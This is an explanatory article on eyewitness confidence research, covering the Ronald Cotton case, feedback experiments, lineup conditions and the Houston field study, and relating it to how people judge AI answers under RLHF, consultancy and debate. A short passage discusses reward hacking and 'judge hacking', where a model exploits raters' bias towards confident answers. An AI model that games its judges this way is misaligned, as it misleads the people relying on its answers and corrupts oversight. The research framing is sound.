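# Eyewitness confidence research and its lessons for humans judging AI arguments

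## What it means for stated confidence to predict accuracy

Eyewitness confidence research is a branch of psychology that studies how well a witness's confidence predicts accuracy. Wrongful convictions gave it much of its urgency. By the time of Wixted and Wells's 2017 review, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, DNA testing had overturned 349 wrongful convictions since 1989, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in more than 70% of them. Most of those witnesses were honest, and by the time of the trial they were sure of their identifications.

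A juror in an eyewitness trial did not see the crime and has to rely on a witness who identifies the defendant with more or less confidence. Someone who reads an AI model's answer to a hard medical or legal question is in much the same position. The model may know more than the reader, its answer is fluent, and the reader lacks the time or training to work it out alone. The juror and the reader both have to decide how much weight to give a confident claim they cannot check. Developers also use people's verdicts on answers to train models, so the reader's decision can influence a model's training.

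### How a lineup works

A lineup is a recognition test for witnesses. In a typical modern lineup, an officer shows the witness photographs of one suspect and at least five fillers, people who resemble the suspect and whom the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent, the culprit is absent and the right answer is "none of these". After the witness picks someone or rejects the lineup, the officer asks how sure the witness is. *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* describes witnesses answering with a number, such as "90%", or in words, such as "very sure".

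If a witness picks at random from a lineup of one suspect and five fillers, five times in six the witness will choose a filler. Because fillers are known to be innocent, the police then know the witness was wrong. Witnesses in real cases often pick fillers. Wixted and Wells liken a lineup made up only of suspects to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". But when a witness picks the suspect, the police cannot tell from the fillers whether the witness was right. To measure how often such picks are right, researchers stage or film a mock crime, so that they know who did it. They then show some witnesses a lineup with the culprit and others a lineup in which another face replaces the culprit's.

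Police often record a witness's confidence without knowing how well it predicts accuracy. In a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute, 84% of the US agencies that ran photo lineups collected confidence statements, but more than half of the respondents had not heard of the recent evidence that initial confidence, stated at the first identification, strongly predicts accuracy. These figures are rough because only 187 agencies replied, about a fifth of those approached.

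### How people judge AI answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' choices between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual formula linking scores to choices. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. Accuracy raises an answer's score only so far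 as raters can recognise it, and a style they like raises the score in the same way. Developers now also train models on tasks where a correct answer can be verified, such as mathematics problems, so the concern about raters applies mainly to other tasks.

In consultancy, one AI model argues for one answer and a judge accepts or rejects it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, at first mostly with human experts standing in for AI. The judge saw a question about a short story and two possible answers, but not the story. A consultant who had read the story argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was correct half the time. Michael and colleagues call this a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a non-expert hears from a single expert who may mislead, and if raters cannot tell true answers from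 false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. "Worst-case" fits because an ordinary model may be right far more than half the time and nobody instructs it to defend a falsehood. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes adding an opponent when a question is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models each give an answer and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. In one example, the models are asked where to go on holiday, and the first answers Alaska and the second Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first model objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport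 takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of either point alone. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test in each setting. If it holds, a confident false claim is a poor strategy because the opponent can expose it. Otherwise, the judge just hears two confident speakers instead of one.

### The speaker's confidence and the judge's

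Stated confidence is the degree of certainty expressed in a witness's testimony or an AI model's output. The judge's confidence is how sure the juror, rater or debate judge is of their verdict. The two can differ widely. A juror may be certain despite a hesitant witness if the other evidence is strong, or may still be in doubt after a witness swears to an identification.

The scoring in the experiment by Michael and colleagues gave judges a reason to report their uncertainty accurately and gave debaters a reason to make the judge certain of the answer they were defending. After each round, the judge entered a probability for each answer. The judge's final score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who had put 90% on the right answer lost 0.15 points, and one who had put 90% on the wrong answer lost 3.3. Under this rule,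 judges do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. A debater's score was the logarithm of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, whether or not it was true.

More recent work also measures the judge's confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after they read a debate between AI models. These ratings do not measure how confident the models sounded, and applying a finding about one kind of confidence to the other would require further evidence.

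### Calibration and high-confidence accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often people are right at each level of confidence. If witnesses are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the identifications they make at 80% confidence are correct.

High-confidence accuracy is the share of high-confidence statements that are correct. It does not require a percentage scale, so it also works for a witness who says "I'm positive". In lineup research, Wixted and Wells calculate it only for witnesses who picked the suspect, because the police do not prosecute fillers. A calibration curve normally counts filler picks as errors. The same witnesses can therefore look overconfident on a calibration curve and still be very reliable on the identifications that reach a court.

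Calibration and informativeness are separate properties of stated confidence. A speaker who is right half the time and attaches 50% confidence to every statement is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help a listener tell which statements to believe. A speaker who says "60%" whenever they are right and "50%" whenever they are wrong is badly calibrated, but a listener who knew this habit could tell exactly which statements were true.

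Early eyewitness studies reported the correlation between confidence and accuracy across witnesses instead of either of these measures. The low correlations helped persuade several US courts that a witness's confidence means little. Wixted and Wells, building on work from 1996 by Juslin and colleagues, explain that this was a mistake because the correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect. Suppose half of a group of witnesses say they are 40% confident and are right 40% of the time, while the other half say 60% and are right 60% of the time. Their calibration is perfect, yet the correlation is only 0.2 because the stated values cover such a narrow range. The correlation is useful to a researcher who already knows which witnesses were right and wants to compare how sure the right and wrong ones were, but a juror wants to know how likely a witness is to be right, given how sure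 the witness is.

### A worked example

High confidence is evidence of truth only if speakers who are right express it more often than speakers who are wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often they do.

In an invented example, speakers make 200 statements, 100 right and 100 wrong. They express high confidence in 60 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so 60 of the 65 confident statements are right. Suppose something such as praise from an officer or rehearsal before a trial then makes the speakers surer without giving them better evidence. They now express high confidence in 80 of the right statements and 50 of the wrong ones, so only 80 of the 130 confident statements are right.

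| | Right statements made with high confidence | Wrong statements made with high confidence | High-confidence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 60/65, or 92% |
| After later events | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80/130, or 62% |

The same statements are right and wrong as before, but everyone sounds surer, including the people who were right, and a confident statement is now much weaker evidence of accuracy. High confidence was at first 12 times as common among right statements as among wrong ones, and is now only 1.6 times as common. The 92% would not have changed if high confidence had risen by the same proportion in both groups, but it rose proportionally more among the wrong statements. Eyewitness researchers call the rise confidence inflation. The uneven rise is realistic, since Wixted and Wells report that confirming feedback raises the confidence of mistaken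 witnesses more than that of accurate ones.

Statements made without high confidence are about equally unreliable at first, when 40 of 135 are right (30%), and afterwards, when 20 of 70 are right (29%). Wixted and Wells similarly conclude that in real lineups, an initial identification made with low confidence is error-prone whether the police ran the test well or badly.

The 92% also depends on half of the statements being right. Multiplying the odds that a statement is right by the ratio just given adjusts for a different split. If only one statement in five is right, the odds start at 1 to 4. A ratio of 12 raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%, while a ratio of 1.6 raises them only to 2 to 5, or 29%. This matters for the police because experiments usually put the culprit in half of the lineups, but real lineups may contain the culprit less often.

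An AI model's confident answers can be highly accurate even when its confidence doesn't help predict which answers are correct. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly and sounds equally certain every time. Its high-confidence accuracy is 95%, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the five wrong answers from the rest. Confidence predicts accuracy only if the model's less confident answers are right less often.

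### When confidence informs, and what happens when judges reward it

Studies of real and simulated witnesses do not all agree on whether stated confidence predicts accuracy. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* puts high-confidence accuracy at about 97% both in a laboratory study and, by a statistical estimate, in a field study with the Houston police. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* tested children and adults who had a better or worse chance to view the events, and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. Wixted and Wells claim a strong link between confidence and accuracy only under what they call pristine conditions, meaning roughly a first, fair, blind lineup with confidence recorded at once. A claim about an AI model's confidence also has to specify its conditions, including the kind of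 question and whether the model stated its confidence before or after arguing for its answer.

The courtroom is a weaker guide to what happens when judges reward confidence, because a rater's verdict can train the next model, whereas a jury's verdict does not train the next witness. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weaker judge to label a stronger model's answers for training, and compares it with consultancy and with judging the answer alone. Once verdicts become training labels, any habit of the judge becomes an incentive for the model. If judges lean towards confident answers, training could increase the share of wrong answers that a model states confidently. That would be the move from 5 to 50 in the invented example, caused by selection rather than by a witness's changing memory.

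Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing the task better. Carro and colleagues use the narrower term judge hacking for cases in which the model exploits the judge's biases. Only experiments on judges and on trained models can show whether a preference for confidence is one of the biases that models learn to exploit.

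## How a hesitant witness became certain: the Ronald Cotton case and the feedback experiments

The best-known case of confidence inflation began in July 1984, when a man broke into an apartment in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old college student. Thompson hesitated before she picked Ronald Cotton from a set of photographs. By his trial she had no doubt, and a jury convicted him largely on her word. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA testing cleared him. Psychologists have since run experiments on how a hesitant witness can become certain.

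### Two lineups and two trials

Thompson had tried hard to remember her attacker. In the Frontline documentary *What Jennifer Saw* (1997), she described briefly switching on lights and looking at his face in the glow of her stereo. She then helped the police make a composite sketch. An anonymous caller told them the sketch resembled Cotton, who worked at a seafood restaurant in the neighbourhood and had a criminal record.

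The police showed Thompson a set of photographs and told her that the man might not be among them, which is good practice. But they may have chosen the photographs poorly. Mike Gauldin, the detective on the case, told Frontline that the police had received six names, including Cotton's, and had built the photo lineup from those six men. If he remembered correctly, all six were possible suspects, and the lineup had no fillers whose selection would have exposed a mistake.

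According to Wixted and Wells, Thompson wavered for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." She remembered the police saying, "We thought this might be the one." The Innocence Project's *New Slate Series on Eyewitness Misidentification*, which summarises an account by the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, adds that they told her she "did great".

A few days later Thompson faced seven men across a table. Each stepped forward, turned round and repeated words that the rapist had used. Cotton's lawyer, Phillip Moseley, recalled that she said, "It's between 4 and 5," asked to see both men go through the routine again, and then chose number 5, who was Cotton. In Frontline's interview *Jennifer Thompson*, she explained that Cotton's hair had confused her because it looked different from his photograph and from the rapist's hair. After she left the room, the police told her that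 she had picked the man from the photograph, and she felt "a huge amount of relief". But Cotton was the only man in both lineups, and he may have looked familiar simply because she had already seen his picture. A second woman, whom the same attacker had raped later on the night he raped Thompson, also viewed the live lineup and picked number 4, an innocent stand-in.

Cotton went on trial in January 1985. The police had found no fingerprints or hairs, and the prosecutor thought Thompson's testimony would be more convincing than any physical evidence he could offer. The jurors never learned that the second victim had chosen someone else. The judge also refused to let a psychologist tell them how Cotton's presence in both lineups could have confused Thompson's memory. They convicted Cotton, and he received a life sentence.

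At a retrial in 1987, the second victim now identified Cotton as well. By then Cotton had met Bobby Poole, a fellow prisoner who, according to another inmate, had admitted to the rapes. Poole appeared in court about 15 feet from Thompson, and she did not recognise him. She told Frontline that it never occurred to her that she had the wrong man. The jury convicted Cotton of both rapes. In 1995 a DNA test excluded him, the police linked Poole to the crime through a stored blood sample, and Poole confessed to both attacks. Two years later Thompson accepted the result, but she still saw Cotton's face when she remembered the night she was attacked.

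### How sure Thompson was at first

Wixted and Wells treat her first identification as a low-confidence one. On their reading, that low confidence was a usable warning in 1984, and the legal system made the mistake by ignoring it and relying on what she said in court. They suggest it is time to exonerate her as well.

Other accounts make Thompson's first statement less clear. In Gronlund and Benjamin's (2018) version, she said "Yeah. This is the one" before she added "I think this is the guy". The Appeal reports that the detective asked her after each lineup whether she was certain, and that she said yes both times, although at the live lineup she had just told him that Cotton looked "the most like" her attacker. That question is a poor measure of confidence because it invites a yes, and nobody appears to have asked her to rate her confidence as a number. Still, her answers mean there is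 better evidence that she hesitated than that she stated low confidence.

Thompson later told Frontline that she "was sure" when she looked at the photograph and sure again at the live lineup. She also recalled that choosing the photograph hadn't taken her very long. A juror who heard only this later account would have had no reason to suspect that she had needed nearly five minutes to choose the photograph, or had been torn between two men at the lineup a few days later.

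Garrett, quoted in The American Prospect, found this pattern in many wrongful convictions. In 57% of the DNA exoneration trials with eyewitness testimony, witnesses had earlier been uncertain, and almost all of them were certain by the trial. We can't tell from such cases what made the witnesses more certain. Between the photographs and the trial, Thompson received praise, saw Cotton again, helped detectives check details of the evidence, and came to feel that the verdict depended on her strength as a witness. Any of these might have been enough to make her certain. To isolate the effect of one, a researcher has to randomly choose which witnesses experience it.

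### What a few words of praise do to a mistaken witness

Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield ran the original experiments in 1998. They showed people a lineup that did not contain the culprit, so everyone who chose a face was wrong. They then told some witnesses, chosen at random, "Good, you identified the suspect," told others that the suspect was a different member of the lineup, and told the rest nothing. Compared with the witnesses who heard nothing, the praised witnesses remembered being more certain of their choice, and those told they had missed the suspect remembered being less certain. Psychologists call this the post-identification feedback effect.

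Wells, Olson and Charman, in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (2003), repeated the design with 253 students and varied the timing. The students watched a one-minute video in which a man on a roof drops an object into an air shaft. The experimenter then told them the man had planted a bomb and asked them to find him among six photographs, none of which showed him. The experimenter encouraged reluctant students to choose, and every student picked a wrong photograph. Students were randomly assigned to hear praise or not.

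The main question was how certain the students had been when they made the identification, before any feedback. If they had remembered accurately, the average answer would have been the same in every group. Students who received no feedback put their earlier certainty at 37% if they answered at once and 44% if they answered two days later. Students who had heard "Good, you identified the actual suspect" put it between 64% and 76%, depending on the timing. The difference was 1.19 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average praised student remembered being more certain than about 88% of the students who received no feedback.

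The praise also changed what the students said about the crime. Although they had all watched the same video, the praised students rated their view of the man at 7.2 to 7.8 out of 10, compared with about 6.2 for students without feedback. They also remembered paying closer attention to his face and deciding faster. They rated their willingness to testify in court at 4.9 to 6.3 out of 10, compared with about 3 for the students without feedback. This is a problem for courts because the US Supreme Court has told judges to weigh a witness's certainty, view and attention when they decide whether an identification is reliable. A single remark can raise what a witness reports for all three, so high ratings on all three are not independent support for the identification.

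When Wells and colleagues asked the students whether the feedback had affected their answer about certainty, 65% of the praised students said no, but they were mistaken. Among students who denied any influence, the praised ones remembered being 26 percentage points more certain than those told they had picked the wrong person. Among students who admitted an influence, the gap was 29 points, which was not significantly different. A lawyer who asks a witness whether the officer's comment made her surer will therefore learn little from a sincere "no".

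Later work has repeatedly confirmed the effect of praise. Steblay, Wells and Douglass's *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014) combined results from 7,000 participants in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia and found large effects across laboratories and procedures. Feedback seems to raise confidence more easily than it lowers it. In the 2003 experiment, students who learned that they had picked the wrong person remembered being about as certain as students who heard nothing. An earlier meta-analysis, Douglass and Steblay's *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (2006), also found smaller effects when it compared discouraging feedback with none.

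### Why witnesses remember being sure

To explain the effect of feedback, Wells and Bradfield argued in 1999 that witnesses rarely store a memory of how confident they were while choosing or how good their view had been. When asked later, witnesses have to work out an answer from whatever they now know. A witness who has heard that she picked the suspect can reason that she must have had a good view and been fairly sure. She experiences this conclusion as a memory and reports it in good faith.

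They tested this by having some witnesses think privately for three minutes, before any feedback, about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how closely they had paid attention. According to Wells and colleagues, this largely erased the effect of the feedback, because those witnesses had formed an opinion before they were praised and could remember that opinion afterwards.

In the 2003 experiment, Wells and colleagues expected a 48-hour delay before the feedback to protect witnesses in the same way, by giving them time to think the event over. The delay had no measurable protective effect. The experiment had only modest power to detect one, so a small benefit is possible, but the result suggests that even with time to think, witnesses do not form a lasting judgement of their own confidence unless something prompts them to. Students who had written their answers down on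 the first day gave very similar answers two days later, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.94. Praised students were consistent too, so a witness who tells the same story twice may be repeating an inflated first version.

The explanation fits Thompson's memory well. The police told her twice that she had chosen the man they had in mind, and she later remembered choosing quickly and with certainty. The explanation fits the effects of discouraging feedback less well. If witnesses simply infer their past confidence from what they now know, students who learned that they had failed should have remembered being much less certain, but in the 2003 experiment they did not. Perhaps people resist an inference that makes them look foolish, but the experiment did not test that.

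### Expectation and rehearsal

An officer can influence a witness without openly saying "good". Garrioch and Brimacombe reported in 2001 that witnesses were more confident when they picked the person the lineup administrator had been led to expect. If an administrator knows who the suspect is, a witness may pick up approval from tone or expression, which can inflate even her first statement of confidence. A blind lineup is meant to prevent this by using an administrator who does not know which member is the suspect.

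Preparing for court can raise a witness's confidence too. In a 1981 experiment, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay briefed some witnesses to a staged theft on the questions they might face in cross-examination. The briefing raised confidence mainly among witnesses who had identified the wrong person. Going over the story in advance may be enough to make a witness surer of it, even if the lawyer doesn't hint at any answer.

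Thompson's second lineup was also a kind of rehearsal. *The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* describes experiments in which witnesses tended to repeat a confident choice at a later lineup, whether or not it was right, and to carry over their earlier confidence. A second identification of the same person is therefore much weaker support than it sounds. However, confidence still strongly predicted accuracy at the repeated lineup, even ten days after the crime, so repetition alone may leave a witness's confidence mostly informative. The praise Thompson received between her lineups is therefore more likely to have made her confidence misleading than the second lineup alone, though the case cannot prove it.

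### Why nobody can subtract the inflation afterwards

Bradfield, Wells and Olson found in 2002 that praise inflates the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, so people who know a witness was praised can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. If praise added 20 percentage points to every witness's confidence, they could do that, except for witnesses who had already been close to 100%.

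Suppose praise raises an accurate witness's confidence from 80% to 90% and a mistaken witness's from 40% to 90%. A juror hears the same number from both. To correct for the praise, the juror would have to subtract 10 points from the accurate witness and 50 from the mistaken one, but the juror was relying on their confidence to tell which was which. A person judging AI answers would face the same problem if approval raised a model's confidence more in its wrong answers than in its right ones, though these experiments tested only people.

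The 2026 experiment in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* shows the loss in real data. Its 1,565 participants watched a video of four football fans attacking a man at a bus station and then saw four lineups, two of which included an attacker. After each response, right or wrong, the screen showed one of two messages. One read, "You did very well! This matches what most people answered." The other said that the response was unexpected and differed from what most people had answered. Each participant saw each message twice, in random order, and rated their confidence directly below the message.

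Among people who correctly picked an attacker, 39% were highly confident (above 70%) after the negative message and 60% after the positive one. Among people who picked an innocent person, the figure rose from 12% to 37%. High confidence was more than three times as common among correct picks as among mistaken ones after the negative message, but only 1.6 times as common after the positive one. The next table leaves out the fillers and shows the share of suspect picks that were correct at each level of confidence.

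| Stated confidence | Correct after the negative message | Correct after the positive message |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–30%) | 142 of 207 (69%) | 53 of 77 (69%) |
| Moderate (31–70%) | 234 of 331 (71%) | 195 of 282 (69%) |
| High (71–100%) | 242 of 277 (87%) | 375 of 484 (77%) |

After the positive message, 74% of all suspect picks were correct, and highly confident witnesses were right only about three points more often than that. After the negative message, the difference was about eleven points, with 76% of all suspect picks correct and 87% of those by highly confident witnesses. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it cannot show the effect of praise alone. The messages were also about other participants' answers, which is weaker confirmation than a detective's word.

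### Confidence with and without a memory behind it

The same experiment helps explain why mistaken witnesses are easier to influence. Its statistical model sorts responses by the process that produced them. When the culprit is in the lineup, the witness may recognise him. A witness who does not recognise him may pick the suspect because his photograph stands out. Otherwise, the witness either guesses, with a one-in-six chance of picking the suspect, or rejects the lineup. The model estimates the probability of each step from how often people picked suspects, fillers or nobody, then estimates how often each process led to high confidence.

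Participants recognised the culprit in about 30% of the lineups that contained him. When they did not, about 6% picked him because his photograph stood out, and a little over half of the rest guessed. Together, these figures imply a correct pick in about 40% of culprit-present lineups, with 30 points from recognition and 10 from guessing or the photograph. About a quarter of the witnesses who picked correctly had therefore not recognised the culprit. The estimate for recognition was the same after both messages, as it had to be, since the message came after the choice. The comparison was mainly a check that the model could separate memory from confidence.

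The feedback affected people's confidence much more when they had guessed than when they had relied on memory. When people had recognised the culprit, or had noticed that he was absent, they were 72% as likely to be highly confident after the negative message as after the positive one. When they had picked someone by guessing, they were only 24% as likely.

In the model, every mistaken pick comes from a guess or from a photograph that stood out, while about three-quarters of correct picks come from recognition. That difference is enough for praise to inflate confidence more among mistaken witnesses. But praise inflates the confidence of a witness who guessed correctly as easily as that of one who guessed wrong. Its effect depends on whether the witness has a memory to rely on, and being right is only a rough sign of that.

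The division is clean partly because the model assumes that a witness either recognises a face or does not. Many memory researchers think recognition is a matter of degree, and they would say the same ratings show feedback affecting weak memories more than strong ones. On either account, the witnesses who remember the least gain the most confidence from being told they were right.

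## How accurate confident identifications are on a first, fair test

Praise and rehearsal can make a mistaken witness certain, as they may have done in the Cotton case, but they can't change what the witness said beforehand. Psychologists have become much more willing to trust that first statement. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* (2026) reports a recent survey in which 90% of memory experts agreed that a witness's confidence can be informative if the police run the lineup well and record the confidence immediately. A similar survey in 2001 found much more scepticism. That is a modest claim, though, and experts still argue about how often confident witnesses are right and how often real police work meets the experiments' conditions.

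### The five pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells took their five conditions from a 1998 white paper written for the American Psychology-Law Society. The conditions are based on comparing a lineup to an experiment, in which the police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit and the witness's choice is meant to test that hypothesis. Each condition removes some way for a witness to pick the suspect, or to become confident in that choice, without remembering the culprit.

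A pristine lineup contains only one suspect, so that most witnesses who guess will pick a filler. If the police suspect several people of the same crime, each suspect needs a separate lineup with separate fillers.

The suspect should also not stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache and only the suspect has one, someone who never saw the crime could pick him out. Researchers check for this by giving the description to such people, called "mock witnesses", and asking them to find the suspect. In a fair lineup of six, about one in six of them should pick him.

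Matching the fillers to the description is not always enough. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. McAlister had become a suspect through a composite sketch that the victim helped to make, so the resemblance was not really a coincidence. Anyone the police find through a sketch will look like the witness's memory of the attacker, whether or not he is guilty. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend fillers who also resemble the sketch, or the surveillance image if the police used one to find the suspect.

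Before the lineup, the officer should warn the witness that the culprit may not be in it, because witnesses often assume that choosing nobody would be a failure. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that this warning lost most of its effect if someone had already led the witness to expect the culprit in the lineup. Those witnesses made more mistaken identifications and were more confident in them. An investigator who phones a witness beforehand and says "we got the guy" could do the same damage.

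The fourth condition is a blind administrator, one who does not know which person is the suspect. An officer who does know can shuffle the photographs in folders or use a laptop whose screen only the witness can see. Blinding is meant to prevent influence that nobody notices. In Garrioch and Brimacombe's experiment, administrators' expectations raised witnesses' confidence, but every administrator believed they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none. Blinding also makes the records more complete. In a 2014 experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, administrators who did not know who the suspect was recorded every choice, while those who did know often failed to record that a witness had picked a filler.

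Finally, the administrator should ask for the witness's confidence immediately after the choice. Before the lineup, witnesses can only say how well they expect to do. Weeks later, their confidence also reflects whatever has happened since. In 1977 the US Supreme Court told judges to consider how certain a witness was at the time of the identification, but courts routinely let witnesses state their confidence at trial instead. If nobody recorded a witness's confidence at the time, asking the witness to recall it doesn't solve the problem, because feedback also changes how sure people remember having been.

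### Why older studies reported weak correlations

In 2014 the American Psychological Association told a court that the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was between "little more than 0 and .29", and 0.41 for certain identifications. Courts had already drawn conclusions from similar numbers. In 2005 Georgia's Supreme Court decided that judges should stop telling jurors to consider a witness's certainty.

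The correlation of 0.41 comes from a 1995 meta-analysis by Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler, which counted only witnesses who picked someone from the lineup. These are also the only witnesses who go on to testify against a defendant. The earliest studies found correlations of 0 to 0.20, partly because they also counted witnesses who rejected the lineup, whose confidence predicts accuracy much less well.

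Even a correlation of 0.41 understates how useful confidence is, because a correlation also depends on how widely the witnesses' stated confidence varies. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, the correlations between confidence and accuracy for two culprits were only 0.32 and 0.36. Yet among witnesses who picked someone, those who were 0–20% confident were right 27% of the time, and those who were 90–100% confident were right 85%.

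Wixted and Wells also obtained the original data from three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 meta-analysis. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.37, so confidence statistically explained only 14% of the variation in accuracy. When they sorted the same identifications by confidence, 61% of suspect identifications were correct at the lowest level and 97% at the highest. A court needs these percentages rather than the correlation, because it has to judge how likely an identification made with a given level of confidence is to be correct.

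### How fillers turn 85% into 97%

The 85% in Brewer and Wells's experiment and the 97% in the reanalysis are different measures. The first counts filler picks as mistakes, and the second excludes them.

In most experiments, the lineups that lack the culprit contain only fillers and no designated innocent suspect. Researchers therefore estimate how many wrong picks from these lineups would have landed on an innocent suspect by dividing the number of wrong picks by the number of people in the lineup. Suppose half of the lineups contain the culprit, and highly confident witnesses pick him 85 times and pick someone from a culprit-absent lineup 15 times. With six people in each lineup, about 2.5 of the 15 wrong picks would have landed on an innocent suspect. The accuracy of suspect picks is then 85 out of 87.5, or 97%.

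The witnesses are no better than before, but most of their mistaken picks now land on fillers. Someone reading a single AI answer has no such protection. Dividing by six also assumes that witnesses are no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one filler. If they were three times as likely to pick him as each of the five fillers, he would receive 5.6 of the 15 wrong picks, and accuracy would fall to 94%.

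### Accuracy at each level of confidence

Wixted and Wells pooled 15 experiments that used a confidence scale from 0 to 100 and lineups designed to be fair. Among witnesses who picked the suspect and were 90–100% confident, 97.1% were correct, and no experiment had a figure below 94%. Among those who were 0–20% confident, 63.7% were correct, and the figure ranged from 38% to 83% across experiments. Random picking would give about 50% in most of these experiments, because half of the lineups contained the culprit. A hesitant identification is therefore only weak evidence of guilt.

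Confident identifications are considerably less accurate when the suspect stands out. In a 2015 study by Wetmore and colleagues, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were always right with fair lineups and right 80% of the time with biased ones. In a 2016 experiment by Colloff and colleagues, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect had that feature in the lineup, about 66% of highly confident suspect picks were correct, compared with about 86% when the lineup was fair. Wixted and Wells could not explain why accuracy with the fair lineups was 86% and not closer to 95%, and they took this as a sign that researchers do not fully understand what determines high-confidence accuracy.

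Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of lineups that contain the culprit. Using the fair lineups from Wetmore and colleagues, Wixted and Wells calculated that high-confidence accuracy would stay above 90% until the base rate fell below 35%. At 35%, low-confidence accuracy would be only 63%. Police can raise the base rate by requiring some evidence before putting someone in a lineup, but they often don't. In 2005, Behrman and Richards examined 306 lineups from Northern California and found no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of them and minimal evidence in another 30%.

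### The Houston field study

Experiments can't show whether frightened witnesses to real crimes judge their own memories as well as volunteers do. To find out, researchers worked with the Robbery Division of the Houston Police Department, which ran 348 photo lineups in 2013. Each lineup had one suspect and five fillers, all strangers to the witness. The investigators who ran the lineups did not know who the suspect was. Some witnesses saw the six photographs together and others saw them one at a time. Those who picked someone described their choice as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative".

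The next table combines the counts for both kinds of lineup from *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, by John Wixted and Laura Mickes. The remaining 130 witnesses picked nobody.

| Stated confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Share of picks that were of the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ("weak tentative") | 15 | 54 | 22% |
| Medium ("strong tentative") | 28 | 33 | 46% |
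| High ("positive") | 71 | 17 | 81% |

If witnesses had been guessing, about 17% of their picks would have been the suspect. Low-confidence witnesses did barely better than that, but high-confidence witnesses did far better.

Nobody knows how many of the 71 suspects were guilty, so the 81% is not an accuracy rate. We can roughly estimate accuracy from the filler picks. Highly confident witnesses picked fillers 17 times, and each lineup had five fillers. If witnesses were as likely to pick an innocent suspect as any given filler, about three of the 71 suspect picks were of innocent people, leaving about 68 (95%) correct. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 11 mistaken picks among the 15 low-confidence suspect picks.

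For a more careful estimate, the researchers used a signal detection model. In this model, every face in a lineup produces a signal in the witness's memory, and the culprit's signal is usually stronger than anyone else's. The witness picks the face with the strongest signal if it passes a threshold, and expresses more confidence if it passes a higher one. In lineups without the culprit, witnesses should pick each of the six people equally often, mostly with low confidence. In lineups with the culprit, many picks should be confident and correct. The Houston data mix both kinds of lineup, so the researchers used the model to find the proportions that best reproduce the observed counts.

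The best fit implied that only 35% of the lineups contained the culprit, so about two-thirds of the suspects were innocent. The estimated accuracy was about 97% for high-confidence identifications and about 50% for low-confidence ones.

Wixted and Mickes tested whether such a model can recover a base rate. They took data from a laboratory experiment by Ayala and colleagues with 6,230 participants and removed the information about which lineups contained the culprit. The model estimated base rates of 45% and 60% when the true rates were 50% and 61%. When they cut the true rate to 35%, the model estimated 32% and 37%. This is good evidence that the method works when lineups are fair.

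Critics of the Houston study doubt that its lineups were fair. The researchers gave mock witnesses the descriptions for 30 randomly chosen lineups, and the mock witnesses picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected if the lineups were fair. But this test shows only whether the suspect fits the description better than the fillers do. It would miss other problems, such as a witness having already seen the suspect's photograph on social media.

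In reply, Wixted and Mickes fitted a version of the model in which innocent suspects could be more tempting than fillers. They found no sign of this bias in the Houston data, and the estimated base rate remained 35%. They had first shown that the model could detect such a bias in simulated data, but the simulation had 100,000 decisions for each type of lineup, and Houston had 348 lineups altogether. The model could miss a modest bias in a sample as small as Houston's, so this result is only moderately reassuring.

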